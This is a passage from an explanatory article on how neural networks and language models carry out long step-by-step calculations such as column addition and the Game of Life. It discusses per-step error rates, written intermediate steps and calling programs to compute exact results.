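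Such calculations can take tens of millions of steps. Even an error rate of one in ten million per step would spoil about 63% of ten-million-step calculations, so the successful models must have been extremely reliable. But success depended on the training schedule, and further training did not always help. The paper notes that matching the recorded steps does not guarantee that a model will keep working on calculations this long.

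Short examples can be enough because a step-by-step method handles inputs of any length by repeating a small set of cases. In column addition, each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. A network that gets all 200 right and always finds the correct column can add numbers of any length. Similarly, the 512 patterns of the Game of Life are enough for any board.

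### Written steps in language models

Many current language models gain a similar advantage by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A transformer that answers directly must do the whole calculation in a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. If it writes down each digit and carry, it can read them back as part of its input. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) explains that updating the state one step at a time reduces a long chain of dependencies to a series of single steps. The paper adds that failures on unfamiliar inputs may matter little in practice if the training data include enough worked steps.

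A model that writes out its steps must still get each one right. If it makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps and doesn't correct its mistakes, it completes a 1,000-step calculation correctly only 37% of the time. It must also find the right digits among everything it has written, the kind of lookup the flip-flop task tests. Liu, Ash and colleagues expected written steps to help, but warned that attention errors could still occur within a single step.

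The single-token answers that Nikankin and colleagues studied are therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do when it writes out its working. A fair test would let the model work in its usual way on problems much longer than its training examples.

### When a program does the calculation

A language model can also write a program, run it and report the result. To add two 40-digit numbers, it only has to write an addition command and copy the numbers correctly. The programming language does the carrying, and many languages can add whole numbers of any length exactly.

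A model can add by calling a program even if its weights don't compute addition. Such a model has not learned the rule, because a rule-like solution is defined by what the weights compute. The model and program together can still get every sum right if the model calls the program correctly. If the model can't run programs, it may start making mistakes on long sums again.

The remaining errors come from the parts that the model still does itself. If it miscopies one digit in 10,000, it will get about 0.8% of sums of two 40-digit numbers wrong, even though the program adds exactly. If the program reads the numbers from a file, the model does not have to copy them. Once somebody has checked such a program, its answers no longer depend on the network.

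A model that writes a correct Game of Life program has produced the rule in a form people can check, even if it would make mistakes when predicting a large board directly. Blazek and colleagues similarly made what their essence networks had learned easier to check by converting the networks into code.

A model that runs a program can calculate exactly, but it still has to find the right rule to program. Given only Blazek and Lin's 56 stripes, it could write a program that correctly implements the wrong rule, because more than one rule fits them.
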